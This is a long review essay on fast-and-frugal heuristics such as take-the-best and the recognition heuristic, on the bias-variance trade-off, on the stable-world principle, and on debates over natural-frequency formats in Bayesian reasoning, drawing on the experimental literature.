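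A larger comparison in 2015, Şimşek and Buckmann's *Learning From Small Samples*, gave a more modest result. It used 63 data sets and trained each method on half the objects in each set. Logistic regression, which predicts one of two outcomes, was right 74.7% of the time, a decision-tree method 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3% and tallying 72.5%. A rule that used only the single best cue scored 73.4%. Şimşek and Buckmann worked at Gigerenzer's institute, so they had no obvious reason to make take-the-best look worse. The results may differ because the 1999 contest had reduced every numerical cue to "high" or "low", which removed detail that regression could have used.

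The simple rules did better when there were only a few comparisons to train on, and tallying was generally the most accurate method. Şimşek and Buckmann explain why such rules learn quickly. Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time, but the learner has to find out which way it points. After one example, the learner has a 70% chance of having the direction right, so it will answer the next question correctly 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. That is 83% of the best possible score, and the percentage is at least as high for a cue of any other accuracy.

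Logistic regression was one of the complex methods in Şimşek and Buckmann's contest, but it now counts as a simple one. In *PMLBmini*, Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024) tested automated machine learning and deep neural networks on 44 data sets of 500 cases or fewer, and found that these methods often failed to do appreciably better than logistic regression.

### Bias, variance and noise

The explanation for these results is a standard formula in statistics:

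expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The same method can make different predictions when trained on different samples from the same source. Its bias, in a different sense from Tversky and Kahneman's, is the gap between its average prediction across many such samples and the truth. Its variance is how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which no method can remove.

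Suppose a bakery opens a new branch and wants to forecast how many loaves it will sell each day. Its other branches average 50. The new branch will average 52 in the long run, though nobody knows this yet, and its daily sales vary around that average with a variance of 100. One manager ignores the branch's own records and forecasts 50 every day. Her forecast has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 2² + 0 + 100 = 104. Another manager forecasts the average of the branch's sales so far. His forecast has no bias, but after five days it has a variance of 100 ÷ 5 = 20, so its expected squared error is 0 + 20 + 100 = 120, which is worse than hers. The two errors are equal after 25 days, and after 100 days his is lower, at 101.

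Take-the-best reduces variance in a similar way. It judges each cue separately and ignores the overlap between them. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that allows for overlap. After choosing the best cue, the greedy version recalculates the validity of the remaining cues, using only the pairs that the first cue failed to separate, and it repeats this at each step. That takes more computation and always fits known data at least as well. But each new calculation uses fewer cases, so the order of the cues depends more on which cases happen to be in the sample. In the German cities test, the greedy version did not share take-the-best's advantage over the more complex methods.

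Gigerenzer and Brighton also ran both versions in two artificial worlds where they knew the true relationships. Take-the-best predicted better in one and worse in the other. It had no bias in either, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference. The article's subtitle is "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", but in both worlds the method with less variance predicted better.

### When does ignoring information pay?

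Stopping early doesn't change take-the-best's answers if each cue has more weight than all the later ones combined. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three cues add up to 7 and can never outweigh the first, so take-the-best gives the same answers as a linear model with those weights. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first, so stopping early will cause some mistakes.

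Take-the-best can lose even where one cue dominates in this way, as it did to the greedy version in the artificial world with unrelated cues. A dominant cue ensures that the rule can represent the truth, but the rule still has to learn the right order of cues from a sample.

Take-the-best does better when several cues largely repeat one another, because the cues it skips would have added little, and a method that tries to estimate their separate contributions can easily get them wrong. Small samples and noisy outcomes increase variance, which also favours simple rules. Early research on tallying found that it did well when the cues were correlated, when they explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, and when there were at most ten cases per cue.

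In marketing, which is a noisy field, experienced managers often treat a customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this rule predicted which customers were inactive better than a sophisticated statistical model of purchasing did.

Todd and Gigerenzer add that simple rules should keep working through some changes in the world, because they expect the most important cues to stay important while weaker influences change. April will probably be rainy in northern countries next year too, but the flowers in May depend on temperature, pests and other things that vary from year to year. This argument about which cues last is plausible, but the contests did not test it. Cross-validation takes the training and test cases from the same data set, so the world does not change between them.

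### Were the contests fair?

When Kaj Sotala summarised the 1996 contest for LessWrong in *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* (2009), a commenter suspected that it could have been rigged, asked how "generic" it was, and suggested drawing the problems from a plausible distribution of real ones. The later contests partly address this objection, since 63 data sets on diverse subjects are much harder to rig than one. But the researchers still used whatever data they could find in textbooks, archives and software packages. Nobody has a representative sample of the problems people face, so an average over data sets does not show how often a simple rule is the right choice in life.

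Other critics argued that take-the-best only looks simple, because someone has to work out the order of the cues first. For the German cities, that would take 30,627 checks (3,403 pairs × 9 cues). Şimşek and Buckmann's results answer this objection well, because their rules reached useful accuracy after a handful of comparisons. The objection applies more strongly to decision trees that doctors use to classify heart attack patients with at most three yes-or-no questions. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that such trees are easy to use but can take a lot of computation to build.

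The choice of opponent matters too. Ordinary regression is easy to beat on small samples, and statisticians had known how to improve it since 1970. Ridge regression keeps the weights small by minimising

squared error on the training data + θ × sum of the squared weights

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Increasing θ adds some bias but reduces variance. In Bayesian terms, θ is the strength of a prior belief, held before seeing the data, that the weights are close to zero.

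Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that the simple rules are an extreme case of the same idea. If the learner knows which way each cue points, strengthening the prior shrinks all the weights towards zero but also makes them more equal. Only the weights' relative sizes matter when comparing two objects, so in the limit every cue counts the same, which is tallying. In a second model, they applied the prior only to what the method learns about the overlap between cues. With an infinitely strong prior and a decision rule that follows the strongest single signal, this model becomes take-the-best.

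Ordinary regression is therefore at one end of a scale and the simple rules are at the other. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole scale on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, and the best results for each data set came from somewhere in the middle. They also found that regression had lost earlier contests partly because it had to estimate the direction of each cue from small samples and sometimes got it wrong. When they gave every method the correct directions, even the regression end of the scale beat tallying.

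Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote that, where less information gives better results, minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if thinking took no effort. This is wrong for the data sets Gigerenzer's group used to make its case, because some use of the ignored information would have improved the predictions.

The bakery example shows why, and also what Gigerenzer can say in reply. After five days, the best forecast gives one-sixth of the weight to the branch's own average and five-sixths to 50. Its expected squared error is about 103.3, which beats both managers. But working out that weight requires knowing how far the branch is from the others, which is what the managers are trying to learn. If they split the weight equally, the error is 106, which is worse than if they had ignored the records. Parpart and colleagues could try every strength of prior and see which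 did best, but a real forecaster has to choose one beforehand. Statisticians have ways to choose it from the data that take a computer little extra work, but a fixed rule may still be better for a person deciding in their head.

### Do complex methods win only in a stable world?

In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), Gigerenzer proposes a stable-world principle, which is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He expects simple rules to do as well or better in uncertain situations.

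In the contests, take-the-best beat regression even on data sets where nothing changed, so stability alone is not enough for the complex methods to win. The amount of data also mattered. When Parpart and colleagues reanalysed the house prices from the 1999 contest, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons but worse after 100.

The 1/N rule's success against optimising investment policies comes closer to testing the principle, because those policies had to predict the next month's returns from past ones. But Markowitz's method would have needed centuries more data to beat 1/N, so it probably lost in large part because it had too little data, whether or not the market was changing.

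Gigerenzer's best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. It missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the normal season, and later overestimated flu for long periods. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer, 2022) compared it with a rule that predicts that the share of doctor visits for flu-like symptoms this week will be the same as the latest share reported. The simple rule's average error was about half as large.

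This is good evidence that a simple rule can beat a particular complex model when people's behaviour changes. It is weaker evidence about complex models in general, since Google's model did not use the recent official figures that the simple rule relied on. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) had already found that combining the searches with those figures worked better than either alone.

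Hurricane forecasting, by contrast, has improved with a complex model. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. Meteorology's version of the flu rule is to assume that a storm will keep moving as it is now, but over five days storms turn too often for that to work well.

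Whether this counts against Gigerenzer depends on what he means by stable. If a stable world is one where outcomes don't vary much, the model has succeeded in an unstable one, because hurricanes are erratic. If it is one where the same conditions keep leading to the same results, hurricanes are mostly stable, because the physics doesn't change and there are decades of records to learn from, whereas a frightening news story can change people's searches for flu symptoms within days. The second meaning fits both cases and is probably more useful, but it makes the principle hard to test unless someone measures how stable a relationship is before the forecasts are scored. Otherwise, anyone can attribute any success of a complex model to stability afterwards, which is the kind of explanation that Gigerenzer objected to in Tversky and Kahneman.

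## Do people use the recognition heuristic and take-the-best?

The contests over German cities and house prices tested how well algorithms predict, which doesn't show whether people use them. Gigerenzer's group claimed that people do use simple rules such as take-the-best. Much of the argument over that claim has been about the first step of the 1996 version of take-the-best, the recognition heuristic, which favours an object the person recognises over one they don't.

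### Why ignorance can be informative

In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. The Germans had all heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. The Americans knew both names, so recognition could not help them.

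Recognition is informative here because newspapers write more about large cities than about small ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The number of articles correlated with the city's population (0.70) and with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it (0.79). Recognition is less informative about some other things. Based on the names that 20 people in Berlin knew, choosing the recognized name would identify the larger of two Indian cities 95% of the time, but the larger of two American banks only 68% of the time. Companies can also buy recognition through advertising without improving what they sell.

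### When knowing less gives better answers

Goldstein and Gigerenzer derived a formula for the score of someone who follows the heuristic whenever possible. Such a person recognises one object in some pairs, neither in others, and both in the rest:

share correct = (pairs with one recognised × α + pairs with neither × ½ + pairs with both × β) ÷ all pairs

The recognition validity, α, is how often the recognised object is the larger one when the person recognises only one of the two. The knowledge validity, β, is how often the person is right when they recognise both. Someone who recognises n of N objects will recognise exactly one object in n(N − n) pairs, neither in (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2, and both in n(n − 1)/2.

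Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, they must pick the larger city. The youngest sister has heard of none of the cities, the middle sister has heard of 50, and the eldest has heard of all 100. When the middle sister recognizes only one city in a pair, that city is the larger one 80% of the time (α = 0.8). When the middle or eldest sister recognizes both cities, she answers correctly 60% of the time (β = 0.6).

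| Sister | Pairs with one recognised | Pairs with neither | Pairs with both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 50% |
| Middle | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6% |
| Eldest | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 60% |

The middle sister wins because she can use recognition in half of the pairs, and recognition is right more often than her elder sister's knowledge. This less-is-more effect occurs whenever α is greater than β and both stay constant. Suppose someone recognises 99 of the cities and then learns the name of the last one. In the 99 pairs that contain it, they used to recognise one city and now recognise both, so their accuracy falls from α to β. Their accuracy on the other pairs stays the same. The best number to recognise is usually in the middle. *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect* uses the sisters' validities in a test with ten objects,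 and recognising six gives the highest score.

In real life α and β change as a person learns more. Goldstein and Gigerenzer allowed for this in a simulation that added German cities in order of their fame among Chicago students. The effect shrank as they supplied more facts about each city, but persisted even with all nine cues from the 1996 contest.

The evidence from people is much weaker. When 52 Chicago students took one test on the 22 largest American cities and another on the 22 largest German ones, they scored 71.1% on the American cities and 71.4% on the German ones. Doing as well on the foreign cities is surprising, but a difference of 0.3 points doesn't show that ignorance helped them. In another experiment, 16 residents of Munich took four weekly tests on American cities, so that unfamiliar names gradually became familiar. Their accuracy on repeated questions fell from 74.8% to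 71.3%. This was significant (p = 0.04) on a one-tailed test, which can detect only a fall, but a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. *Empirical tests of the recognition heuristic* (Pohl, 2006) reported four experiments with cities and other geographical objects, and found either no less-is-more effect or a small one.

### Does anything override recognition?

The formula assumes that people follow the heuristic whenever they recognise only one object. Goldstein and Gigerenzer put this claim strongly, writing that "no other information can reverse the choice determined by recognition". By their account, a person who has heard of only one of two cities will choose it as the larger, even if everything else they know about it suggests that it is small. Psychologists call such a rule non-compensatory, because other evidence cannot outweigh the first cue.

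Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 22 Chicago students to compare the sizes of the largest German cities in pairs. When the students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time. To see whether contrary evidence would change this, the researchers taught another 21 students which of eight well-known German cities had a football team in the top league, and that cities with a team were larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. When these students then had to choose between a city they had never heard of and a familiar city they had just learned had no team, they still chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 cases (92%), and 12 of the 21 did so every time.

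Students who weighed recognition against the information about teams would also have chosen the familiar city, because the evidence against it was weak. Only 5 of the 22 cities that the students had not learned about had a team. If the unfamiliar city was one of these, it had a 78% chance of being larger, and otherwise the students had to guess. On that information alone, the unfamiliar city was larger with a probability of 5/22 × 0.78 + 17/22 × 0.5, or about 56%. Recognition, which favoured the familiar city, was right about 80% of the time in Goldstein and Gigerenzer's survey of Chicago students. If the two cues are independent, combining them gives the familiar city about a 76% chance of being larger.

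*The Recognition Heuristic in Memory-Based Inference* (Pachur, Bröder and Marewski, 2008) describes an experiment by Newell and Fernandez (2006) that avoids this problem. When Newell and Fernandez repeated the football study, only 72.6% of judgments agreed with the heuristic. In a second condition they made it more likely that an unrecognised city had a team, and agreement fell to 55.5%. People who ignored everything but recognition would have answered the same way in both conditions.

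Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, tested the recognition heuristic with places that people recognise for reasons other than their size. He asked 50 people at Stanford to compare the sizes of nearby cities, such as Sausalito and Milpitas, with those of invented ones, such as Heingjing. They chose the real city as larger in only 37% of the 81 pairs where they recognised it but not the invented one. He then gave 172 undergraduates a similar test with places such as Chernobyl, Nantucket and Timbuktu, and they chose the real place just over 40% of the time.

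Pachur and colleagues object that the people in the first experiment probably knew how small the nearby cities were. Sausalito has about 7,000 inhabitants, so anyone who took Heingjing for a typical Chinese city could deduce that Heingjing was larger, whereas the heuristic is meant for cases where people have to infer the answer from uncertain cues. The objection is fair for the first experiment but weaker for the second, because Oppenheimer picked places whose size the students were unlikely to know.

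*Recognition is used as one cue among others in judgment and decision making* (2006), by Richter and Späth, reports three experiments with students in Cologne. In the first, 42 students judged which of two animal species had the larger population. Recognition strongly affected their answers, but less so when they also knew whether a species was endangered. Pachur and colleagues reply that knowing whether a species is endangered is also close to knowing the answer.

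That reply does not work for the other two experiments. In one, 32 students learned three facts about each of 16 airlines, such as whether it had a good reputation, and then chose the safer of two airlines. They chose the unrecognised airline 2% of the time when all three facts favoured the one they recognised, and 33% of the time when all three counted against it. They also took longer to decide in the second case, 1.47 seconds instead of 0.95. In the other experiment, 28 students compared American cities after learning which of them had an international airport. They chose the recognised city in 98% of pairs if it had an airport, 94% if they had learned nothing about it, and 82% if it had none. Recognition was the most important cue in both experiments, but the students didn't ignore the others.

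Pachur and Marewski, who supported the recognition heuristic, wrote a paper with Bröder, a sceptic. They suspected that laboratory methods had encouraged people to use extra cues, since many of the critics had taught their participants the names, the facts, or both. In their own experiments, participants used names they already knew and had to recall any other facts from memory. About 85% of the inferences followed recognition even when three cues contradicted it. But only about half of the participants chose the recognised object regardless of how many cues contradicted it, while the others took the cues into account.

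The first group is the best evidence that anyone uses the heuristic in its strong form. But its members also tended to give higher estimates of how well recognition predicts the answer. Someone who weighed all the cues but gave recognition far more weight than the others would make the same choices.

### Agreement is not use

Suppose a woman never relies on recognition alone, but her knowledge of cities gives her the right answer 90% of the time. If the recognised city is larger in 80% of pairs, she will choose the recognised city in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. An experimenter who counted only how often her choices agreed with the heuristic might conclude that she used it most of the time.

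Pohl compared pairs in which the recognised object was the right answer with pairs in which it was the wrong one. People who follow recognition alone can't tell these apart, so they should choose the recognised object equally often in both. Pohl's participants chose it more often when it was right, so they must have been using something else they knew.

Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2010), in *One-Reason Decision Making Unveiled*, developed a way to measure how often people rely on recognition alone. Their r-model is a multinomial processing tree, a model that estimates the probabilities of mental steps nobody can observe from the frequencies of different answers. When a person recognises only one object, the model assumes that they decide by recognition alone with probability r. Otherwise they decide by their knowledge, which is right with probability β. The person therefore chooses the recognised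 object with these probabilities:

if it is the larger: r + (1 − r) × β

if it is the smaller: r + (1 − r) × (1 − β)

Pairs in which the person recognises both objects provide an estimate of β. If someone has a β of 0.6 and chooses the recognised city 92% of the time when it is larger and 88% when it is smaller, both figures fit an r of 0.8. If the recognised city is larger in 80% of pairs, this person's choices match the heuristic 91% of the time, but the person uses it only 80% of the time. The gap widens as people know more, because good knowledge also usually leads them to choose the recognised city.

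The model assumes that people either decide by recognition alone or are no more accurate than when they recognise both objects. Someone who treats recognition as one strong cue among several fits neither description. For such a person, the model will either fit the data badly or count some of the weighing as use of the heuristic, so a high r does not prove that people decided by recognition alone.

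The heuristic's defenders have also made their claim more modest. In 2002, Goldstein and Gigerenzer proposed that recognition alone decides the inference whenever people recognise only one of two objects. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, claim that it consistently predicts the inferences of "a substantial proportion of individuals", even when other cues contradict it. Pachur, Todd, Gigerenzer and colleagues, in *The recognition heuristic*, a review from the same year, say that it applies mainly under uncertainty and not when people have more conclusive knowledge. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes a similar consensus that the heuristic accounts for some people's behaviour in some circumstances, especially when they have a reason to save effort. The experiments support this consensus but not the original claim, and the only direct repetition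 of the football study among them produced much lower agreement than the original.

### Who takes the best?

Take-the-best predicts how people search as well as what they choose, since people using it should stop looking up cues once one separates the two options. Pachur and colleagues cite a review of 45 studies that traced how people look up information, which concluded that non-compensatory strategies were dominant. Bröder has criticised conclusions drawn from such studies. Many other rules are also non-compensatory, so the review doesn't show that people follow the particular steps of take-the-best.

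Newell and Shanks (2004) studied how people chose between companies in an invented stock market. Participants saw some company names many times, learned that these familiar companies tended to do better, and could pay for advice from three experts. When only one of two names was familiar, they still bought advice 48% of the time. When the advice favoured the unfamiliar company, they chose it in almost 60% of cases. In a second experiment, only a quarter of participants decided as the recognition heuristic predicts. But participants knew they recognised the companies only because the experimenters had shown them the names, which gave them a good reason not to rely on recognition alone.

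Richter and Späth summarise the experiments on take-the-best. Bröder, and Newell and Shanks, found that the cost of acquiring information affected whether people used it. The format of the information also had an effect. Bröder found that people switched between take-the-best and strategies that weigh several cues, depending on which paid better, and that intelligence affected how much they switched. All of these studies found large differences between individuals. Similarly, for the recognition heuristic, McCloy and Beaman found that more of people's choices agreed with the heuristic when they were put under time pressure and given Oppenheimer's cities.

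It is not surprising that costs matter. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, the best cue gives the right answer 75% of the time, and adding a second cue raises this to 78%. The second cue is then worth 0.3 cents. If it costs a cent, stopping after the first cue is sensible, and anyone who compared costs with benefits would do the same. Gigerenzer's school makes a more distinctive prediction, that people will often ignore further cues even when they are free, because using them would not improve the answer. The experiments with airlines and airports are closer to this case, since the students had already learned the facts and only had to remember them, and many of them used what they knew.

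### Can a toolbox explain anything?

Gigerenzer's school describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" from which people select the heuristic that suits the task. Unless the theory predicts which heuristic people will select, it is hard to refute, because its proponents can attribute a choice of the recognised city to the recognition heuristic and any other choice to another heuristic. Gigerenzer made the same complaint about representativeness and anchoring.

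Oppenheimer used his own results to support the point. His participants did the same task as Goldstein and Gigerenzer's, and only the cities were different. If the participants switched to another tool, something they knew about Sausalito must have made them switch. But people who have already considered what they know about Sausalito are not deciding by recognition alone, and the process is neither as fast nor as frugal as the theory says.

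In 2011, Gigerenzer and Goldstein responded by distinguishing recognition from a separate process of evaluation. According to *The Simple Life*, Pachur and Hertwig had already suggested that people evaluate the heuristic before they apply it. Adding this step fits the experiments better than the original account, because it allows people to disregard recognition when they know that a city is small. Adding it also concedes much of Oppenheimer's argument. The evaluation needs its own rules, and if it can draw on anything a person knows, the heuristic no longer ignores that knowledge.

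The experiments on costs, payoffs and time pressure provide a partial answer, because researchers can measure all three beforehand and predict that they will make simple rules more common. The theory can therefore be tested on groups. It doesn't predict which rule a particular person will use on the next pair, and much of the large variation between individuals remains unexplained.

Other researchers have proposed replacing the toolbox with a single process that can produce both one-reason decisions and careful weighing. Newell (2005) compared it to an adjustable spanner. In this account, people gather evidence until one option's lead reaches a threshold, which can vary between people and between tasks. Suppose the best cue gives one city 3 points, and the next two cues give the other city 2 points each. A person with a threshold of 3 stops after the first cue and chooses the first city,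 as take-the-best would. A person with a threshold of 4 continues until the cues run out, then chooses the second city because it leads by 4 points to 3.

The spanner explains intermediate cases, like Richter and Späth's airline experiment, more naturally than a switch between separate tools. But as Richter and Späth admit, it doesn't predict what sets the threshold, so a researcher who can choose the threshold after seeing the data has nearly as much freedom as one who can choose the tool.

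*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) offers a possible reason for stopping early. In an ordinary Bayesian model, more evidence can't be expected to make judgments less accurate, so there is no obvious reason to ignore free information. But the paper argues that when people don't know how reliable their own weights for the cues are, they have a rational incentive to stop after a few highly valid cues. If so, people should rely on fewer cues when they are less sure how much each one is worth. Experimenters could test this by varying participants' experience with the cues. The paper tests its argument on language models, so it leaves open whether people stop for this reason.

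## Is the human mind built to reason with frequencies?

Gigerenzer's group defended simple rules as substitutes for calculation. It also argued that untrained people can reach the answers Bayes' rule gives if they get the numbers as counts. Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that human minds evolved to learn about chance by counting events, so they handle counts well and the probability of a single event badly.

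### Five hunts out of twenty

*Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1996) argues from what early humans could observe. Nobody can see that today's hunt in the north canyon has a 25% chance of success, because the hunt either succeeds or fails. But a hunter can remember that 5 of the last 20 hunts there succeeded. Cosmides and Tooby infer that any evolved mechanism for reasoning about chance should use counts as both input and output. Such a mechanism would make errors on problems about the probability of a single event, just as a calculator built for decimal numbers would make errors on binary ones.

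Counts also keep information that a percentage loses. Unlike 25%, "5 out of 20" shows how much experience the estimate is based on, and after another failure the hunter can easily change it to 5 out of 21. When winter comes, the hunter can go back over the same memories and count only the winter hunts.

Many psychologists expected people to rely on error-prone shortcuts because the brain's capacity is limited. Cosmides and Tooby reply that a pocket calculator can apply Bayes' rule, and that the brain already handles vision, which takes far more computation. Foraging bumblebees also seem to be good at statistics, with much smaller brains. This is a strong objection to the argument from limited capacity, but it shows only that a mechanism for Bayesian reasoning could have evolved. Cosmides and Tooby claim only that at least one human mechanism works with counts, and they think it likely that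 others do not.

### The mammography problem

The best-known test of the idea concerns a 40-year-old woman who has had a positive mammogram at a routine screening. The probability that a woman in her position has breast cancer is 1%. If she has cancer, the probability of a positive result is 80%. If she doesn't, it is 9.6%. How likely is it that she has cancer? The researcher David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70 and 80%. Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

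(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or 7.8%

The same problem is easier with counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 do not have cancer, but about 950 of them test positive too. That makes 1,030 positive tests, of which 80 come from women with cancer:

80 ÷ 1,030 = 7.8%

These are natural frequencies, the counts someone would get by following 10,000 women through screening. They already reflect how rare cancer is, since a rare disease produces few true positives. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes a hypothetical old physician in a society without writing. Among the people she has seen with a certain symptom, 8 had a disease and 95 did not. When a new patient has the symptom, she can put the chance of disease at 8 in 103 without knowing how common the disease is.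 If people's experience usually comes in this form, they have little need to attend to base rates.

Counts can also be scaled so that each group is the same size, which psychologists call normalised frequencies. For example, 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 of every 1,000 women without it. Because both groups have 1,000 members, the numbers don't show that cancer is rare, and the reader has to put that information back by multiplying by the base rate.

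### What the experiments found

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this kind. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, in two of four versions. The versions used either probabilities or natural frequencies, and gave either the usual three pieces of information or only the two needed for the answer (in the cancer problem, how many women test positive and how many both test positive and have cancer). An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a Bayesian method.

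| Information given | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 16% | 46% |
| Two pieces | 28% | 50% |

Mentioning groups of people was not enough to improve students' answers. In a second study, 15 students at Konstanz did no better on problems that gave percentages of women ("1% of women") than on problems that gave probabilities for one woman.

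Cosmides and Tooby used a problem that most of the staff and students tested at Harvard Medical School had got wrong. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease? If the test never misses a case, the answer is about 2%, but only 18% of the Harvard group had said so. Cosmides and Tooby gave different versions of the problem to groups of 25 Stanford students. On the original version, 12% were correct, compared with 76% when the problem and the question used counts. In another version, students had a grid of 100 squares, each representing a person. They circled the people with the disease and filled in those who tested positive, and 92% then gave the right answer.

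The rise from 12% to 76% exaggerates the effect of the format, because the original question was also unclear. It left out how often the test detects the disease and didn't define "false positive rate". Some students probably thought that 5% of positive results were false, which would make the popular answer of 95% correct. When Cosmides and Tooby cleared up these points but kept the percentages, 36% of students solved the problem. The fairer comparison, between 36% and 76%, still shows a large difference. Seven of the nine students who solved the clarified version had written down their calculations, and all seven had imagined a population and counted the people in each group. The only student whose notes showed an attempt at Bayes' formula got the wrong answer, 99.905%.

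Natural frequencies also help experts. In *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999), 8% of physicians came close to the right answer to the mammography problem with probabilities, and 46% with natural frequencies. These physicians had 14 years of experience on average. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015), 1 of 24 physicians solved a similar problem about colon cancer with probabilities, and 16 of 24 with natural frequencies. The researchers also gave medical students harder problems, with several tests or three possible diseases, and natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points.

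### How large is the effect?

Most people do worse than the students at Stanford and Salzburg. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) set out to reconcile twenty years of research. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the averages from the full meta-analysis, published in 2017. People solved 4% of problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, a sixfold improvement that still left about three quarters of the problems unsolved.

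The benefit also depends on the task. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, found that people did better on questions about frequencies only when the solution took a single step and the data were also in frequencies. When the question concerned a group of a different size from the one in the data, people did better if it asked for a probability. This makes sense because someone with data on 103 positive tests and a question about 500 has to rescale the counts, whereas a probability stays the same.

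In a study of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

### Counts or nested sets?

None of these results requires an evolutionary explanation. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that natural frequencies would help by shortening the calculation, which should help any reasoner, however its mind came about. They also note that young children can count long before they understand fractions. People may therefore find counts easier because they learn them earlier and practise them more.

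The main rival explanation is the nested-sets account, defended by Girotto and Gonzalez and by Barbey and Sloman. Like Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of the Linda results, it holds that the format helps because it shows which cases fall inside which. Once people see that the 80 women with cancer and a positive test are among the 1,030 with a positive test, they know to divide 80 by 1,030. If so, any format that makes the sets equally clear should work just as well, even if it doesn't use counts.

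Lewis and Keren tested whether counts help without the nesting. Ayal and Beyth-Marom report that 30% of their participants were correct with natural frequencies, but only 4% with normalised ones. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their hypothesis had always been about natural frequencies, not counts in general. That is fair, since the 1995 paper defined its frequency format as the result of observing cases as they occur. But it also means that much of the benefit comes from how the numbers are arranged.

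Their best evidence that counts matter in their own right is the bottom row of the Salzburg results, which compares the two versions with two pieces of information. Both give the size of the larger set and of the part that matters, one as 10.3% and 0.8%, the other as 103 and 8 women out of 1,000. Students did much better with the counts, by 50% to 28%. However, the version with counts asked them to fill in "___ out of ___", where they could simply copy the two numbers, while the other asked for one woman's probability as a percentage. This may account for some of the difference.

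Girotto and Gonzalez kept the nesting but tried to remove the counts. They told people that Mary, who was taking a medical test, had a certain number of "chances" out of 10 of showing a symptom, and that some of these chances were associated with the disease. People reasoned well about these problems, and Girotto and Gonzalez took this as proof that single-event probabilities don't hinder reasoning. In *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, Brase and Hill (2015) object that "3 chances out of 10" is effectively a count. In an experiment by Brase, people did better with explicit frequencies than with chances. Those who said afterwards that they had thought of the chances as frequencies also did better than those who said they had thought of them as probabilities.

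Brase and Hill think this last result favours the ecological account, because everyone had read the same numbers. But the participants chose their own interpretation, and people who are good at such problems may be more likely to imagine a series of cases. Brase's experiments with pictures are better evidence, because the experimenter decided what people saw. Rows of small figures, which look like individual cases, helped more than overlapping circles, which show the sets but contain nothing to count. Circles with dots inside them came in between. Brase and Hill acknowledge that another group tried several kinds of picture and found that none helped.

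Brase and Hill also complain that the nested-sets researchers have only renamed natural sampling, the process of observing cases one by one. Brase and Hill are largely right. But if the two accounts agree on why the arrangement of the numbers helps, evolution is needed only to explain the smaller advantage that counts have over other ways of showing the same sets.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Your Evolved Intuitions* complained that evolutionary psychologists "predict" things they already know. Cosmides and Tooby avoided this problem by predicting that people would improve further the more they were led to think in counts, and the students who filled in the squares did improve further. But the nested-sets account predicts the same result, because those students were also drawing one set inside another.

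The accounts differ more clearly about the kind of thinking involved. According to Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer's *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, the evolutionary account implies that people process natural frequencies automatically, while the nested-sets account implies that they analyse them deliberately. Chapman and Liu's result fits the nested-sets account better, since an automatic mechanism shared by all humans should not work mainly for people who are good at mathematics.

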